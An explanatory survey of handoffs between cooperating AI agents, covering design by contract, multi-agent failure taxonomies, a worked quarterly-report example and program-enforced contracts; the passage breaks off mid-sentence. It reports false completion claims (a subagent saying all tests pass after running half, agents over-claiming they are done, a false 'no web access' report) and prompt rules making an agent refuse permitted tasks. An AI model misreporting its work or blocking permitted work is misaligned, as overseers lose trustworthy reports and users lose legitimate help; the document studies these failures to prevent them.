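# Interface contracts and handoff verification between cooperating AI agents

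## Handoffs between AI agents and the methods borrowed to secure them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools. For example, it may search a folder, run a program and use the output to choose its next step. A handoff is the transfer of a task or its result from one agent to another, along with the associated information and responsibility. The second agent has to rediscover, guess or do without anything the first leaves out. An interface contract is a written statement of what each side of a handoff must supply and may rely on. Handoff verification is checking that both sides kept to the contract.

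Most groups of agents have a simple hierarchy. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, divides a task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines the results. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, compares five ways of arranging agents and recommends starting with this one for most uses, because it covers the widest range of problems with the least coordination. This arrangement is also widespread. *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, lists seven coding tools that support subagents, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The groups can be very large. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

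### Why divide the work, and why the note is short

A language model works from the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount. On a long task, everything an agent reads or does builds up there, causing problems well before the window is full. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, describes "context pollution", in which logs and exploratory notes bury the useful information, and "context rot", in which performance declines as less relevant detail accumulates. A subagent can read dozens of files in its own window and send back a page, so that only the page enters the orchestrator's window.

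Speed is another reason to split up work, because independent parts can run at the same time and the whole takes only as long as the slowest part. Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit gives the example of a code review in which separate subagents check style, security and test coverage simultaneously. Subagents can also specialise. One that moves databases can have detailed instructions for rolling back a failed change, which would be clutter for the other agents. One that reviews documents can have tools for reading and searching but none for editing, which also prevents it from damaging the files by accident.

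The isolation that makes subagents useful also makes handoffs risky. In Anthropic's toolkit, an ordinary subagent starts without the conversation that led to its task. Its parent passes it only the text of the assignment, so that text must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. The parent gets back only the subagent's final message, which it may summarise in its own answer. A requirement can therefore be lost when the parent writes the assignment, and a finding can be lost when the subagent writes its final message or when the parent summarises it.

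Some systems can pass on the whole history. Anthropic's toolkit, for example, has a "fork", a subagent that begins with a copy of the conversation so far. But including the full history can make the handoff much longer. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured the first message that a coding agent received when it inherited another agent's work. The median length was 87,000 characters with the full record of the earlier agent's actions and about 10,000 with written notes instead, of which some 7,000 were present even without the notes. Leaving out the history can also be useful. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) recommends a fresh subagent for reviewing finished work because it does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the conversation that produced the work.

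Agents can hand off work through shared files as well as messages. In OpenAI's multi-agent system for developers, the main agent and its subagents share a file system when the task needs one, so a subagent can save a finished spreadsheet where the others can open it. But a file that holds the result of a decision may not include the reasons for it.

### Three moments in a handoff

Agents hand off work when one assigns a task to another, when a different agent takes over partway through, and when the finished work is returned. Each kind of handoff has its own document and typically loses different information.

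The brief is the message that assigns a task to an agent. OpenAI advises developers to give each subagent a clear question and an expected result. In the Fermat project, the lead agent had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers had instructions to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Asking helps when a brief is visibly vague, but much less when it is clear but incomplete, because the subagent can't tell that the orchestrator left out a requirement.

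In a takeover, one agent inherits another's unfinished task. KC and Budathoki call the agent that started the task the predecessor and the one that inherits it the successor. They started a coding agent on 75 software repair tasks and interrupted it at fixed points: after its first change to the program, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. They then gave a successor the files as the predecessor had left them, either alone or with some record of what the predecessor had done. Across three successor models, adding any such record cut the median number of logged actions and tool results by 20 to 59 percent compared with the files alone. The share of tasks solved also rose, though less evenly, by 1 to 15 percentage points.

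Successors that received only the files could see the current code, but not why a line had changed or which test had already failed, so they had to work that out again. This took the most work after a failed test, when the predecessor had learned the most. Successors then needed a median of 122 logged events with the model Qwen and 191 with Devstral, compared with 99 and 175 across all interruption points. The remedy is a handoff note, the text or record that the receiving agent gets instead of the sender's full history.

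A long task can require handoffs even when only one kind of agent works on it. An engineer at Anthropic describes clearing a coding agent's context window and starting a fresh agent from a structured note, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared what it took to be its limit. With the next model, Opus 4.5, the engineer dropped these resets. Better models therefore remove some handoffs, which is a reason not to build more handoff procedures than the current model needs. Large teams of agents still need shared records. Early attempts at Anthropic's original Fermat project failed when the agents lost track of the project's state, according to Martin, and the later team of 1,000 used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work.

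The delivery is the work product an agent hands back, together with its report on the work. The report can be wrong, as when a subagent says that all tests pass but ran only half of them. Addy Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, observes that models asked whether they are done answer "yes" more often than they should. Technical signals can also be misread. In OpenAI's system, a completed "wait" action does not mean that the subagent finished its task. If a subagent checking security finds a flaw that affects another subagent's analysis of the architecture, the orchestrator must notice the connection and forward the finding. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

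Docker, whose software runs teams of agents, uses "handoff" more narrowly, only for cases where the receiver takes over the conversation with the user. It has a separate operation for delegating a subtask and collecting the result. The distinction is useful because in a handoff of Docker's kind, the sending agent isn't waiting to inspect the result.

### Three older traditions

Long before there were AI agents, people had to divide work between parties who could not see everything the other saw. The most direct ancestor of the interface contract is design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed together with the programming language Eiffel, first released in 1986. He drew on earlier work by Floyd, Hoare and Dijkstra on proving programs correct. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) explains the idea with a courier in Paris. The customer must supply a package of at most 5 kilograms,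 with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each party's duty benefits the other, since the customer can count on the four hours and the courier need not deal with parcels that are too heavy or unpaid. Meyer proposed writing such terms into software wherever one part of a program calls another.

One of Meyer's own examples is a small function that adds an item to a tree, the kind of structure in which a computer keeps folders inside folders. It shows the three sorts of term a contract can contain:

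- A **precondition** is what must be true before the receiver starts. Here, the new item must actually exist. Meeting the precondition is the duty of the sender, the part of the program that calls the function.
- A **postcondition** is what must be true when the receiver delivers. After the function has run, the new item names the current folder as its parent, and the folder has exactly one more child than before. This is the receiver's duty.
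- An **invariant** is what must stay true throughout. In a tree where each folder has at most a left and a right child, any child must name as its parent the folder that holds it, whatever anyone adds or moves.

Eiffel requires an invariant to hold only before and after each operation, so a function may break it temporarily while it runs. This is harmless when the changes stay inside a computer's memory. An agent that can send e-mail or publish a page doesn't have this leeway, because nobody can take back what it sent while the invariant was broken.

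Contracts may suit agents too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. A contract makes a handoff more like using a tool. But contracts fit agents less closely than they fit Eiffel programs, because Meyer's conditions are expressions that a computer can evaluate as true or false, while much of what one agent asks of another is ordinary prose.

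Components that work alone can fail together, so programmers test each one by itself and then use integration testing to check the connections between them. A test of a single component will miss a fault in a connection. The Anthropic engineer who experimented with context resets found such a fault in a program that a single agent had written. The engineer had asked for a tool for making simple video games. The result had the expected screens, and the game's characters appeared on them, but nothing responded to the player's input. The connection between the character definitions and the part that runs the game was broken, and nothing in the interface showed where. Two agents with separate context windows have more opportunity to leave such a gap than one agent has in its own work.

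Hospital researchers have studied what gets lost when a doctor or nurse hands over responsibility for patients at a change of shift, and whether a fixed order of topics, or having the receiver repeat the essentials aloud, preserves more of it. Some of what matters may be only in the outgoing person's head, such as a test result still due or a concern missing from the chart. Anthropic, in a passage Osmani quotes, similarly compares agents to engineers working in shifts who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift. The comparison with hospital shifts is weaker in one respect, because a nurse with a question can usually telephone the colleague who went home, whereas a predecessor agent can answer only if the system has kept its session and can resume it.

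### A quarterly report

Suppose a company wants a quarterly report for its investors. An orchestrator assigns agent A to extract sales from three regional ledgers, agent B to prepare the forecast, and agent C to write the report. The ledgers contain the following.

| Region | Figure in the ledger | Unit | Sales in euros | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4,200 | thousands of euros | 4,200,000 | no restriction |
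| South | 3,100,000 | euros | 3,100,000 | no restriction |
| West | 1,900,000 | euros | 1,900,000 | unaudited; not for publication before finance signs off |

The true total is 9.2 million euros. Suppose A's brief is to return the quarter's sales figure from each ledger. A returns 4,200, 3,100,000 and 1,900,000, all of which match the ledgers. B receives the three numbers under the heading "sales", adds them to get 5,004,200 and applies a sound forecasting method to the sum. C writes up the result clearly and copies each figure correctly. The report understates the company's sales by 4,195,800 euros, or about 46 percent, and North, its largest region, makes up less than a thousandth of the reported total. Yet 5,004,200 is an unremarkable number for a company to report, so nothing about it would alert a reader to the error.

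It is hard to say which agent made the mistake. A did what the brief asked. B could have wondered why one region was so small, but some regions are small, and the unit was in a ledger that B never opened. The error arose in the handoff, because B received a number without its unit.

Even with the right units, the report can disclose a figure that it shouldn't. If A converts everything to euros, B works from 9.2 million and the arithmetic is correct. But if A passes on the three regional figures without mentioning the status of the West ledger, C will print West's 1.9 million, and the company will have given investors an unaudited number that finance had not cleared. Omitting the West line would not be enough, since a reader could subtract the other two regions from the total. Checking the sums will not catch the problem, because they are correct. A's delivery left out a constraint, which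 is a requirement that limits how a task may be done or how a fact may be used. C needed that constraint to decide what to put on the page, but only A had opened the ledger that contained it.

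## How handoffs fail, and when one agent should keep the work

The faults in the quarterly report are invented, but researchers have recorded thousands of runs in which groups of agents failed, often in similar ways. The record of a run, called a trace, contains the messages the agents exchanged and the actions they took, so a reader can often find where a requirement or a fact was lost.

### What went wrong in the recorded runs

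Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced MAST, a widely used taxonomy of these failures. With six expert annotators, they worked out 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's model o1 then labelled a larger collection, which in the current version holds 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, the software packages with which developers build groups of agents. The 14 kinds form three groups:

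- **System design** accounts for about 44.2 percent of the labelled failures. For example, an agent keeps repeating a step.
- **Misalignment between agents** accounts for 32.3 percent. For example, an agent goes ahead with an ambiguous request instead of asking about it.
- **Verification** accounts for 23.5 percent. For example, an agent stops before the task is finished, or a check passes faulty work.

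The 32.3 percent is not the share of failures that handoffs cause, because handoff problems can also fall into the other categories. A brief that omits a requirement could count as a design failure, and an orchestrator that accepts a bad delivery has failed at verification.

The traces come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the percentages are a poor guide to late-2026 systems. The kinds of failure have changed less. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) found related problems with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent worked in its own sealed environment, with documents and permissions that the others could not see, and some agents represented opposing parties, such as a buyer and a seller.

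In one legal scenario, the lead agent listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet of sales data as "not provided", although both files were with agents it had never contacted. Lead agents had a directory of their colleagues, but whether they used it depended mostly on whether the task said that a colleague held something. Some sent requests but filed the final document before the replies arrived, which happened more often in larger teams. The limits on a subtask could also change during the handoff. For example, a price ceiling or a required approval could be dropped.

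In the traces of these runs, agents sometimes redid a colleague's calculation but never checked a colleague's factual claim against a source. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could fetch pages from the command line. A false report like this can stop a whole team from trying to use the web. In the quarterly report, B would likewise accept A's figures without checking them, even if it could open the ledgers.

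To find the cause of such a failure, an investigator needs to know what information each agent had. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, includes a case in which an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4.8 assigned a subagent to write a program for reviewing contracts. The orchestrator's own instructions specified that the contents of each attached file would arrive in a field named "file_data". Its brief to the subagent mentioned the files but not the field name. The subagent guessed three other names, and the finished program never read the contract it was meant to review.

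*AppSci-Bench* calls this a hand-off loss because the orchestrator had the field name but did not include it in any message. If the orchestrator had never obtained the name, the cause would be an elicitation gap, and a fuller brief could not have helped. If the subagent had received the name and used a different one, the cause would be an implementation error.

A team of agents can fail even when none of their messages is faulty. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a planner, an executor and a verifier a joint limit of 20 commands. Each agent had good reasons for the commands it ran, but the team exceeded the limit in all five runs. When the agents could see a running count, they still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. The overruns stopped when the harness, the ordinary program that carries out the agents' commands, refused the 21st command. Five runs of one task are few, but it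 is clear enough that the team exceeded the limit because it was shared and no agent was responsible for it.

Heng also proves when an agent has too little information to be sure of acting correctly. Let $x$ be a possible state of the world, $C(x)$ the actions that are valid in that state, and $\Omega(x)$ what the agent observes. The agent can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every observation $y$, the states that produce $y$ have at least one valid action in common:

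$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

If $k$ states look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them, an agent that guesses can guarantee a success rate of at most $1/k$.

Agent B is in this position when it sees North's 4,200 without a unit. If the ledger is in thousands of euros, total sales are 9.2 million. If it is in single euros, they are 5,004,200. No total is right in both cases, and better reasoning cannot change that. Asking A for the unit would be right in both, if B noticed it was missing. In Heng's test, a model solved 40 of 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event. When Heng hid the event, the model solved 12 to 17, whether it reasoned longer, voted or split into roles. Chance would give about 13.

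A group of agents can also have the right answer and discard it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Its taxonomy of failures is based on 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer after more than one round. In 94.9 percent of these, the agents failed to correct or recover from an error. In 83.4 percent, something went wrong in how they reached agreement, such as settling too early. Correct answers held by a minority often disappeared, especially in larger groups. The models were open-weight, and many were small. A debate is not quite a handoff, but an orchestrator that receives two conflicting deliveries also has to choose between answers.

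### How far the counts can be trusted

The taxonomies divide failures differently, but they overlap on two: an agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, and agents build on a wrong claim that nobody tested. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, compared the failure categories in 27 papers and found that independent teams had reached similar groupings, including MAST's. They take this as evidence that the groupings are real, but grant that other researchers might group the failures differently. Only two of the 27 papers were mainly about coordination between agents, so the agreement is weaker support for claims about handoffs.

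A sample of failed runs cannot show which faults cause failure, because successful runs may contain the same ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both kinds of run. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71 percent of failed runs but also in 59 percent of successful ones. Incorrect verification was a much better marker of failure, appearing in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues made a similar comparison with 500 successful debates, 91.2 percent of which contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of both successful and failed debates. Agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60 percent of failed debates and 8 percent of successful ones. Even these gaps show only an association, since a hard question could produce both the wrong framing and the wrong answer.

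A successful result can also hide faults. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an agent can deliver a correct document but leak confidential data while producing it, and a score for the document would not reflect the leak.

The labels are uncertain too, because language models assign most of them. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, several models judged the same failures from the same inputs and disagreed about the causes. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, reread traces that MAST's data labels as misalignment between agents. They set aside 258 of an initial 423 because the "partner" was only a tool that executed code, with no knowledge or intentions to misjudge. In a separate pass over 242 traces from other frameworks, they found 39 that clearly showed an agent failing to account for what a partner knew. Their criteria were strict because they wanted material for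 test questions, and many of the remaining traces may show other kinds of coordination failure. Even so, MAST's 32.3 percent can't be read as a rate of misunderstandings between agents.

### From symptom to cause

The categories are more useful for diagnosing failures than for predicting them. The table starts with what an orchestrator or a human reader would notice, and its examples come from the quarterly report.

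| Symptom | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver guesses, or reports that something does not exist | Missing input | C writes that no forecast is available, because it never received B's |
| Each step looks right, but a value is wrong by a large or round factor | Changed meaning or unit | North's 4,200 thousand euros become 4,200 euros |
| The work is accurate but breaks a rule | Lost constraint | C prints West's unaudited figure |
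| Two agents do the same job, or nobody does it | Unclear owner | A and B both convert North to euros, which turns 4.2 million into 4.2 billion |
| The report on the work claims more than the files show | False completion | A reports three ledgers read after opening two |
| Parts of the result disagree | Unmerged contradiction | The text gives sales of 9.2 million, while the forecast starts from 5.0 million |

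One symptom can have several causes. C might print West's figure because A never passed on the restriction, or because C received the restriction but treated it as advice. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines this kind of weakening in handoffs between agents.

Unclear ownership is hard to detect from inside a task, because each brief may be clear by itself and the conflict may show only when the briefs are compared. Anthropic deliberately created such a conflict by telling three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another.

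### Dividing a task by what someone can check

Handing over a task needs a reason, because an agent that keeps the whole task doesn't have to write a brief and can't misread what another agent delivers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, offers a rule called contract-first decomposition, under which a task is delegated only if someone can verify its outcome precisely.

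The delegating agent applies the rule to each part of a proposed division. If a part's result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent divides that part again. It continues until every part has an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated code test. It assigns the work only after that, with a specification that includes each agent's role, the resources it may use and how often it must report.

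The paper also describes a complexity floor. The overhead of negotiating, writing the contract and checking the result can outweigh the value of a short, predictable, low-stakes task, so an agent should do such a task itself. Irreversible actions, such as sending an external e-mail or deleting a database, call for tighter limits on the agent's authority than writing a draft does.

The rule works well for the sales figures in the quarterly report. Anyone with the ledgers can check the three figures, and a few lines of code can check their sum. The forecast is harder, because nobody will know whether it was right until the next quarter ends. Dividing it further helps somewhat, because that separates a calculation that a program can repeat from an assumption about growth. But the assumption remains a judgement however finely the orchestrator divides the work. Tomašev and colleagues accept that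 work of low verifiability needs either a highly trusted agent or resource-intensive oversight.

Repeated division also creates more handoffs, and a unit or a restriction can be lost at each one. Some requirements apply only to the whole. Heng had agents with separate views merge systems of names and definitions, and 9 of 40 merges contained naming conflicts. Checking the systems in pairs caught none of them, while a check across the whole network removed all nine. The restriction on West's sales also has to be checked across the whole, because a page with the company's total and a page with the figures for North and South can each pass inspection but together reveal West's figure.

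The paper argues for contract-first decomposition but reports no experiment on it. The argument is most convincing as a reason to refuse a handoff, because assigning a part that nobody can check is risky. Even if every part can be checked, the combined result still needs its own check.

### The case for keeping the work with one agent

*Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) measured how often an important fact discovered by one agent failed to reach the agent that had to act on it. The agents played bank analysts, who must screen customers and escalate suspicious cases. They worked in three arrangements with the same tools and rules: one agent, a pipeline of three agents, and an orchestrator with subagents. The counts below are for facts that had to cross two handoffs in the two multi-agent arrangements.

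| Model | One agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The facts that one agent dropped caused another to miss risks and raise false alarms. When a summary left out a hidden owner of a company, the bank failed to screen that person. When a summary left out that a customer's birth date and nationality did not match those of a politician with the same name, the orchestrator escalated an innocent customer's case.

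The zero in the rise from 0 to 85 percent follows from the definition, because a single agent has no handoff at which to lose anything. It doesn't show that the agent acted on what it knew. Only 8 of 596 episodes met all the requirements for success, so none of the arrangements did the job well. With Qwen, the orchestrator and its subagents discovered relevant facts in 27 of 100 cases, against fewer than 20 for the single agent, but then lost most of what they had found. The low losses with gpt-4.1-mini suggest that much of the problem lies in how well a model writes its summaries.

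*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reviews a theoretical result by Tran and Kiela that also favors using one agent. A summary cannot contain more information about a task than the material it summarizes, so given the same amount of reasoning, a single agent should do at least as well as a team that passes summaries. This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context window. The case for teams starts from the fact that a single agent doesn't do this on long tasks.

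### When a fresh context is worth the loss

Anchan and Sen tested how a long context affects gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They put an instruction at the start, a word problem at the end and up to 63,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant text in between. Its arithmetic got only slightly worse, but at the greatest length the model left out the required answer line in 25.5 percent of its responses, compared with none without the filler. So a single agent can also miss a requirement, even one that is still in its context window.

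Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express the trade-off as a formula. Let $M$ be everything in the first agent's context and $m$ the note it passes on. The gain from handing over is

$$G = H(M \mid m) - \beta\,\Delta(m)$$

where $H(M \mid m)$ is the amount of material the note leaves out, $\Delta(m)$ is the part of that material the next agent needed, and $\beta$ is the weight of that loss. Leaving things out is a benefit because it removes distraction. The researchers expect $\beta$ to be larger for stronger models, which cope better with a long context and so have less to gain from a short one.

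They tested this with 18 comparisons. In each, one version kept the full history across a fixed series of subtasks, and the other gave each subtask to a separate agent with only a note. The table shows the change in score on three of the tests, in percentage points, from using separate agents.

| Test | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
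| WorkBench, office tasks | Exact IDs, times and addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | Consistency across the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

Separate agents helped when a short note was enough, but helped less or did harm when the next agent needed exact details. The strongest of the three models lost the most on the travel plans. That model is still far below the best models of late 2026, and the trend is hard to extend to them because greater capability has opposing effects. A stronger receiver has less to gain from a short context, but a stronger sender, judging by Li and Wang's results, writes a better note.

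The length of the task matters too. Anchan and Sen compare an "attention tax", the extra errors an agent makes as its context fills, with a "handoff tax", the loss each time a fresh agent starts from a note. They measure errors on a logarithmic scale, $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step fails. Suppose this measure rises by $\lambda$ for each token in the context, each step adds $k$ tokens, a note takes up $s$ tokens, and each handoff costs $h$. If a fresh agent takes every step, splitting starts to win at a task length of

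$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k} \right\rfloor + 1$$

With the paper's illustrative values ($k = 400$, $s = 300$, $\lambda = 0.000005$ and $h = 0.02$), the threshold for splitting a task is 22 steps. Doubling the handoff term $h$ raises it to 42. If a model's error rate did not rise with context length, this argument would not justify splitting a task of any length.

They then had gpt-oss-20b keep the running balance of a ledger in which some entries referred back to earlier ones by number only. One version used a single agent throughout. The other started a fresh agent every five transactions, with a note giving the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions. From separate measurements of the two taxes, the researchers predicted that splitting would win beyond about 10 transactions. It won at all three lengths they tried:

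| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

No experiment used fewer than 20 transactions, so the crossover remains untested. A system that gets one long ledger in ten right is also no use to an accountant, and ordinary code would do this job perfectly. The result is still good evidence that a handoff can be worthwhile when the note has a fixed list of contents suited to the task.

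Where to divide the work matters as much as whether to divide it. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues on investors' transactions buried in long price tables. An expert's design, which used ordinary code to direct separate agents for each investor, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost about 16 percent more. Frameworks that devised their own arrangement of agents gained at most 6.6 points on the same task. The investors were independent of one another, so the expert could divide the work without making one agent depend on another.

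Agents can also work on independent parts at the same time. A forum post about Anthropic's experiments, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, reports that groups of agents find highly parallel tasks far easier. Independent review is another good reason to use a second agent. Anchan and Sen predict that a reviewer with a fresh context will catch more errors than an agent rereading its own work, but they say this still needs testing. The reviewer must also open the sources, which the agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' traces did not do unprompted.

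Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work and to watch where it falls short. For the quarterly report, that is one agent, because three short ledgers fit easily into one context window, and the units and the restriction on West matter at every later step. A second agent with access to the ledgers could then review the draft. With three hundred ledgers, splitting the work would make more sense. A separate agent could read each ledger in parallel, and a program could check every figure against its source. Each agent would then have to return the amount, the unit and the status, because the agent writing the report would no longer see the ledgers.

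## What the sender and the receiver should each promise

If A must return a unit and a status with every amount, someone has to write that duty down so that B and C can rely on it. The logic for doing so is older than design by contract. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for what a program achieves, now usually written

$$\{P\}\;Q\;\{R\}$$

A Hoare triple means that if condition $P$ is true before program $Q$ starts, condition $R$ will be true when $Q$ finishes. In a handoff, $P$ is the precondition, $Q$ is the receiver's work and $R$ is the postcondition. If the job is to add up sales, $P$ might be "the input is three amounts in euros" and $R$ might be "the output is their sum in euros".

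The triple guarantees nothing about the result if $P$ is false at the start, and it doesn't guarantee that $Q$ will finish. Both gaps are more serious with agents than with ordinary programs, because a language model given bad input can still write a plausible answer, and two agents can keep messaging each other for days.

### Duties, benefits and blame

Meyer calls the part of a program that asks for work the client, and the part that does it the supplier. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software*, an introduction to design by contract, gives the example of adding an entry to a table of limited size, where each entry has a name called a key.

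| | Duty | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Client (sender) | Make sure that the table is not full and the key is not empty | Gets back a table with the new entry under its key |
| Supplier (receiver) | Record the entry under its key | Need not deal with a full table or an empty key |

The terms also determine when the client may refuse the work. In an earlier chapter, *Design by contract*, Meyer imagines a client who provides a hectare of land for a building of at least three storeys, costing at most one million francs. The client can reject a building that is too low or too expensive, but can't reject it over the windows if the contract didn't mention them. Likewise, an orchestrator has no grounds to reject a delivery over a requirement it never stated.

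A broken term also shows where to look for the fault. Eiffel Software's tutorial attributes a broken precondition to a bug in the client, and a broken postcondition or invariant to a bug in the supplier. Suppose B's contract requires amounts in euros and the orchestrator passes on A's figure of 4,200 for North. This breaks the precondition, so the fault lies with the orchestrator, the sender in this call. Telling A or B to be more careful would not fix it.

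Eiffel Software reserves contracts for communication between pieces of software and uses ordinary checks for bad input from people. Agents fall in between, because they are software but their messages can be as unpredictable as a person's. In Eiffel, a receiver can rely on the sender to meet the precondition. Between agents, it is safer for the receiver to check the precondition when a message arrives, even though a breach is still the sender's fault.

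### Replacing an agent

Companies often replace the model behind an agent with a cheaper or newer one. Design by contract has a rule for this, which Meyer developed for replacing one software component with another: the replacement may demand no more and must deliver no less. If the old agent has precondition $P$ and postcondition $R$, and the new one has $P'$ and $R'$, the replacement is safe when

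$$P \Rightarrow P' \quad\text{and}\quad R' \Rightarrow R$$

A new A that can also read scanned ledgers passes, because it still accepts every input the old A accepted. If the new A needs the ledgers converted to another format first, it fails, because the orchestrator never promised to convert them. It also fails if it returns only the total, because C needs the regional figures.

A new agent that adds content to a delivery does not necessarily deliver more, and may break the contract. If the contract forbids personal data in the delivery, for example, an agent that adds the names of the largest customers has broken it, however helpful the names might be.

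### Joining two agents

When B's work builds on A's, the two contracts have to fit. If $R_A$ is A's postcondition and $P_B$ is B's precondition, the condition for the chain is

$$R_A \Rightarrow P_B$$

Every delivery that A's contract allows must be one that B can start from. If this holds and both agents keep their contracts, then A's precondition is enough to guarantee B's postcondition. In the quarterly report it fails:

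| Number passed on | A's postcondition: matches the ledger | B's precondition: sales in euros |
|---|---|---|
| North, 4,200 | met | broken |
| South, 3,100,000 | met | met |
| West, 1,900,000 | met | met |

One counterexample is enough to disprove the implication, and an orchestrator could have found this one by comparing the two conditions before either agent started. A check of data types would not have found it, because A returns three numbers and B expects three.

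The orchestrator can repair the chain by having A convert to euros, by having B accept amounts in any stated unit, or by putting a small conversion program between them. It must choose only one, so that North's sales are not converted twice.

*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes contracts that would miss this kind of error. Each contract lists the items that an agent needs and the items it must produce, such as a plan or a review log. A's delivery to B would have passed, because the sales figures were all there. The researchers combined these contracts with typed messages and checks between stages, then used a model judge to count failures. On short programs, the count fell from 256 to 92 with GPT-4.1-nano and from 112 to 34 with DeepSeek-V3. On larger programs, it fell only from 103 to 90 with GPT-4.1-nano. The researchers did not test the contracts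 alone, so the contracts' share of the gain is unknown.

### Promises that depend on the surroundings

A precondition describes the start of the work and a postcondition describes the end. In between, an agent may take dozens of steps while tools return results and other agents change files. Assume-guarantee contracts, which engineers use for software-controlled machines, cover the whole run. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) apply them to agents in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*.

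Let $E$ be all the runs in which the surroundings behave as the contract assumes, and $G$ all the runs in which the agent does what it guarantees. If $M$ is the set of runs the agent can actually produce, it keeps the contract when

$$M \subseteq G \cup \overline{E}$$

where $\overline{E}$ means everything outside $E$. Every run must therefore meet the guarantee or fall outside the assumption. In an example from the paper, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service sends false data, a refund over the true limit does not break the agent's contract.

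A contract whose assumption can never hold is worthless, because any agent would satisfy it. Xiao and colleagues therefore check that $E$ is not empty and that at least one behaviour can satisfy the contract. They treat other agents' actions as part of the surroundings, and their software reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee. In the quarterly report example, it would correctly show that B's input was wrong and its forecasting was not, but the investors would still have the wrong figure.

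They also tested whether enforcing contracts with a program works better than putting rules in a prompt. They gave customer-service agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 tasks in each of seven areas. A written procedure permitted some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
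| Second model judges every action | 24% | 98% |
| Program enforces contracts | 90% | 98% |

The prompt made the agent too cautious, and the problem grew with the number of rules. On tasks with at least ten rules, the agent completed only 18 percent of what the procedure allowed. The enforcing program can also report what is missing, such as a policy check required before a refund, so the agent can correct itself and continue.

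When the researchers switched to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45 percent with the prompt but stayed at 98 percent with the contracts. Enforced promises can thus keep working after a change of model that makes written instructions less effective. Newer models may follow long instructions better than these two. The rules in this test also concerned amounts, permissions and the order of actions, which a program can check more easily than whether a forecast is reasonable.

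### Promises that hold with some probability

The same language model can keep a rule in one run and break it in the next, so a contract that can only be kept or broken may be too strict. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes a contract with preconditions, invariants, governance rules and recovery. Invariants apply to the state of the work, while governance rules apply to actions, such as spending or using a tool. Recovery is a set of corrective steps, such as prompting the model again with the rule it broke.

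Invariants and governance rules can be hard, meaning that the agent must never break them, or soft, meaning that it may break them briefly. An agent has what Bhardwaj calls $(p, \delta, k)$-satisfaction if, given that the preconditions held at the start:

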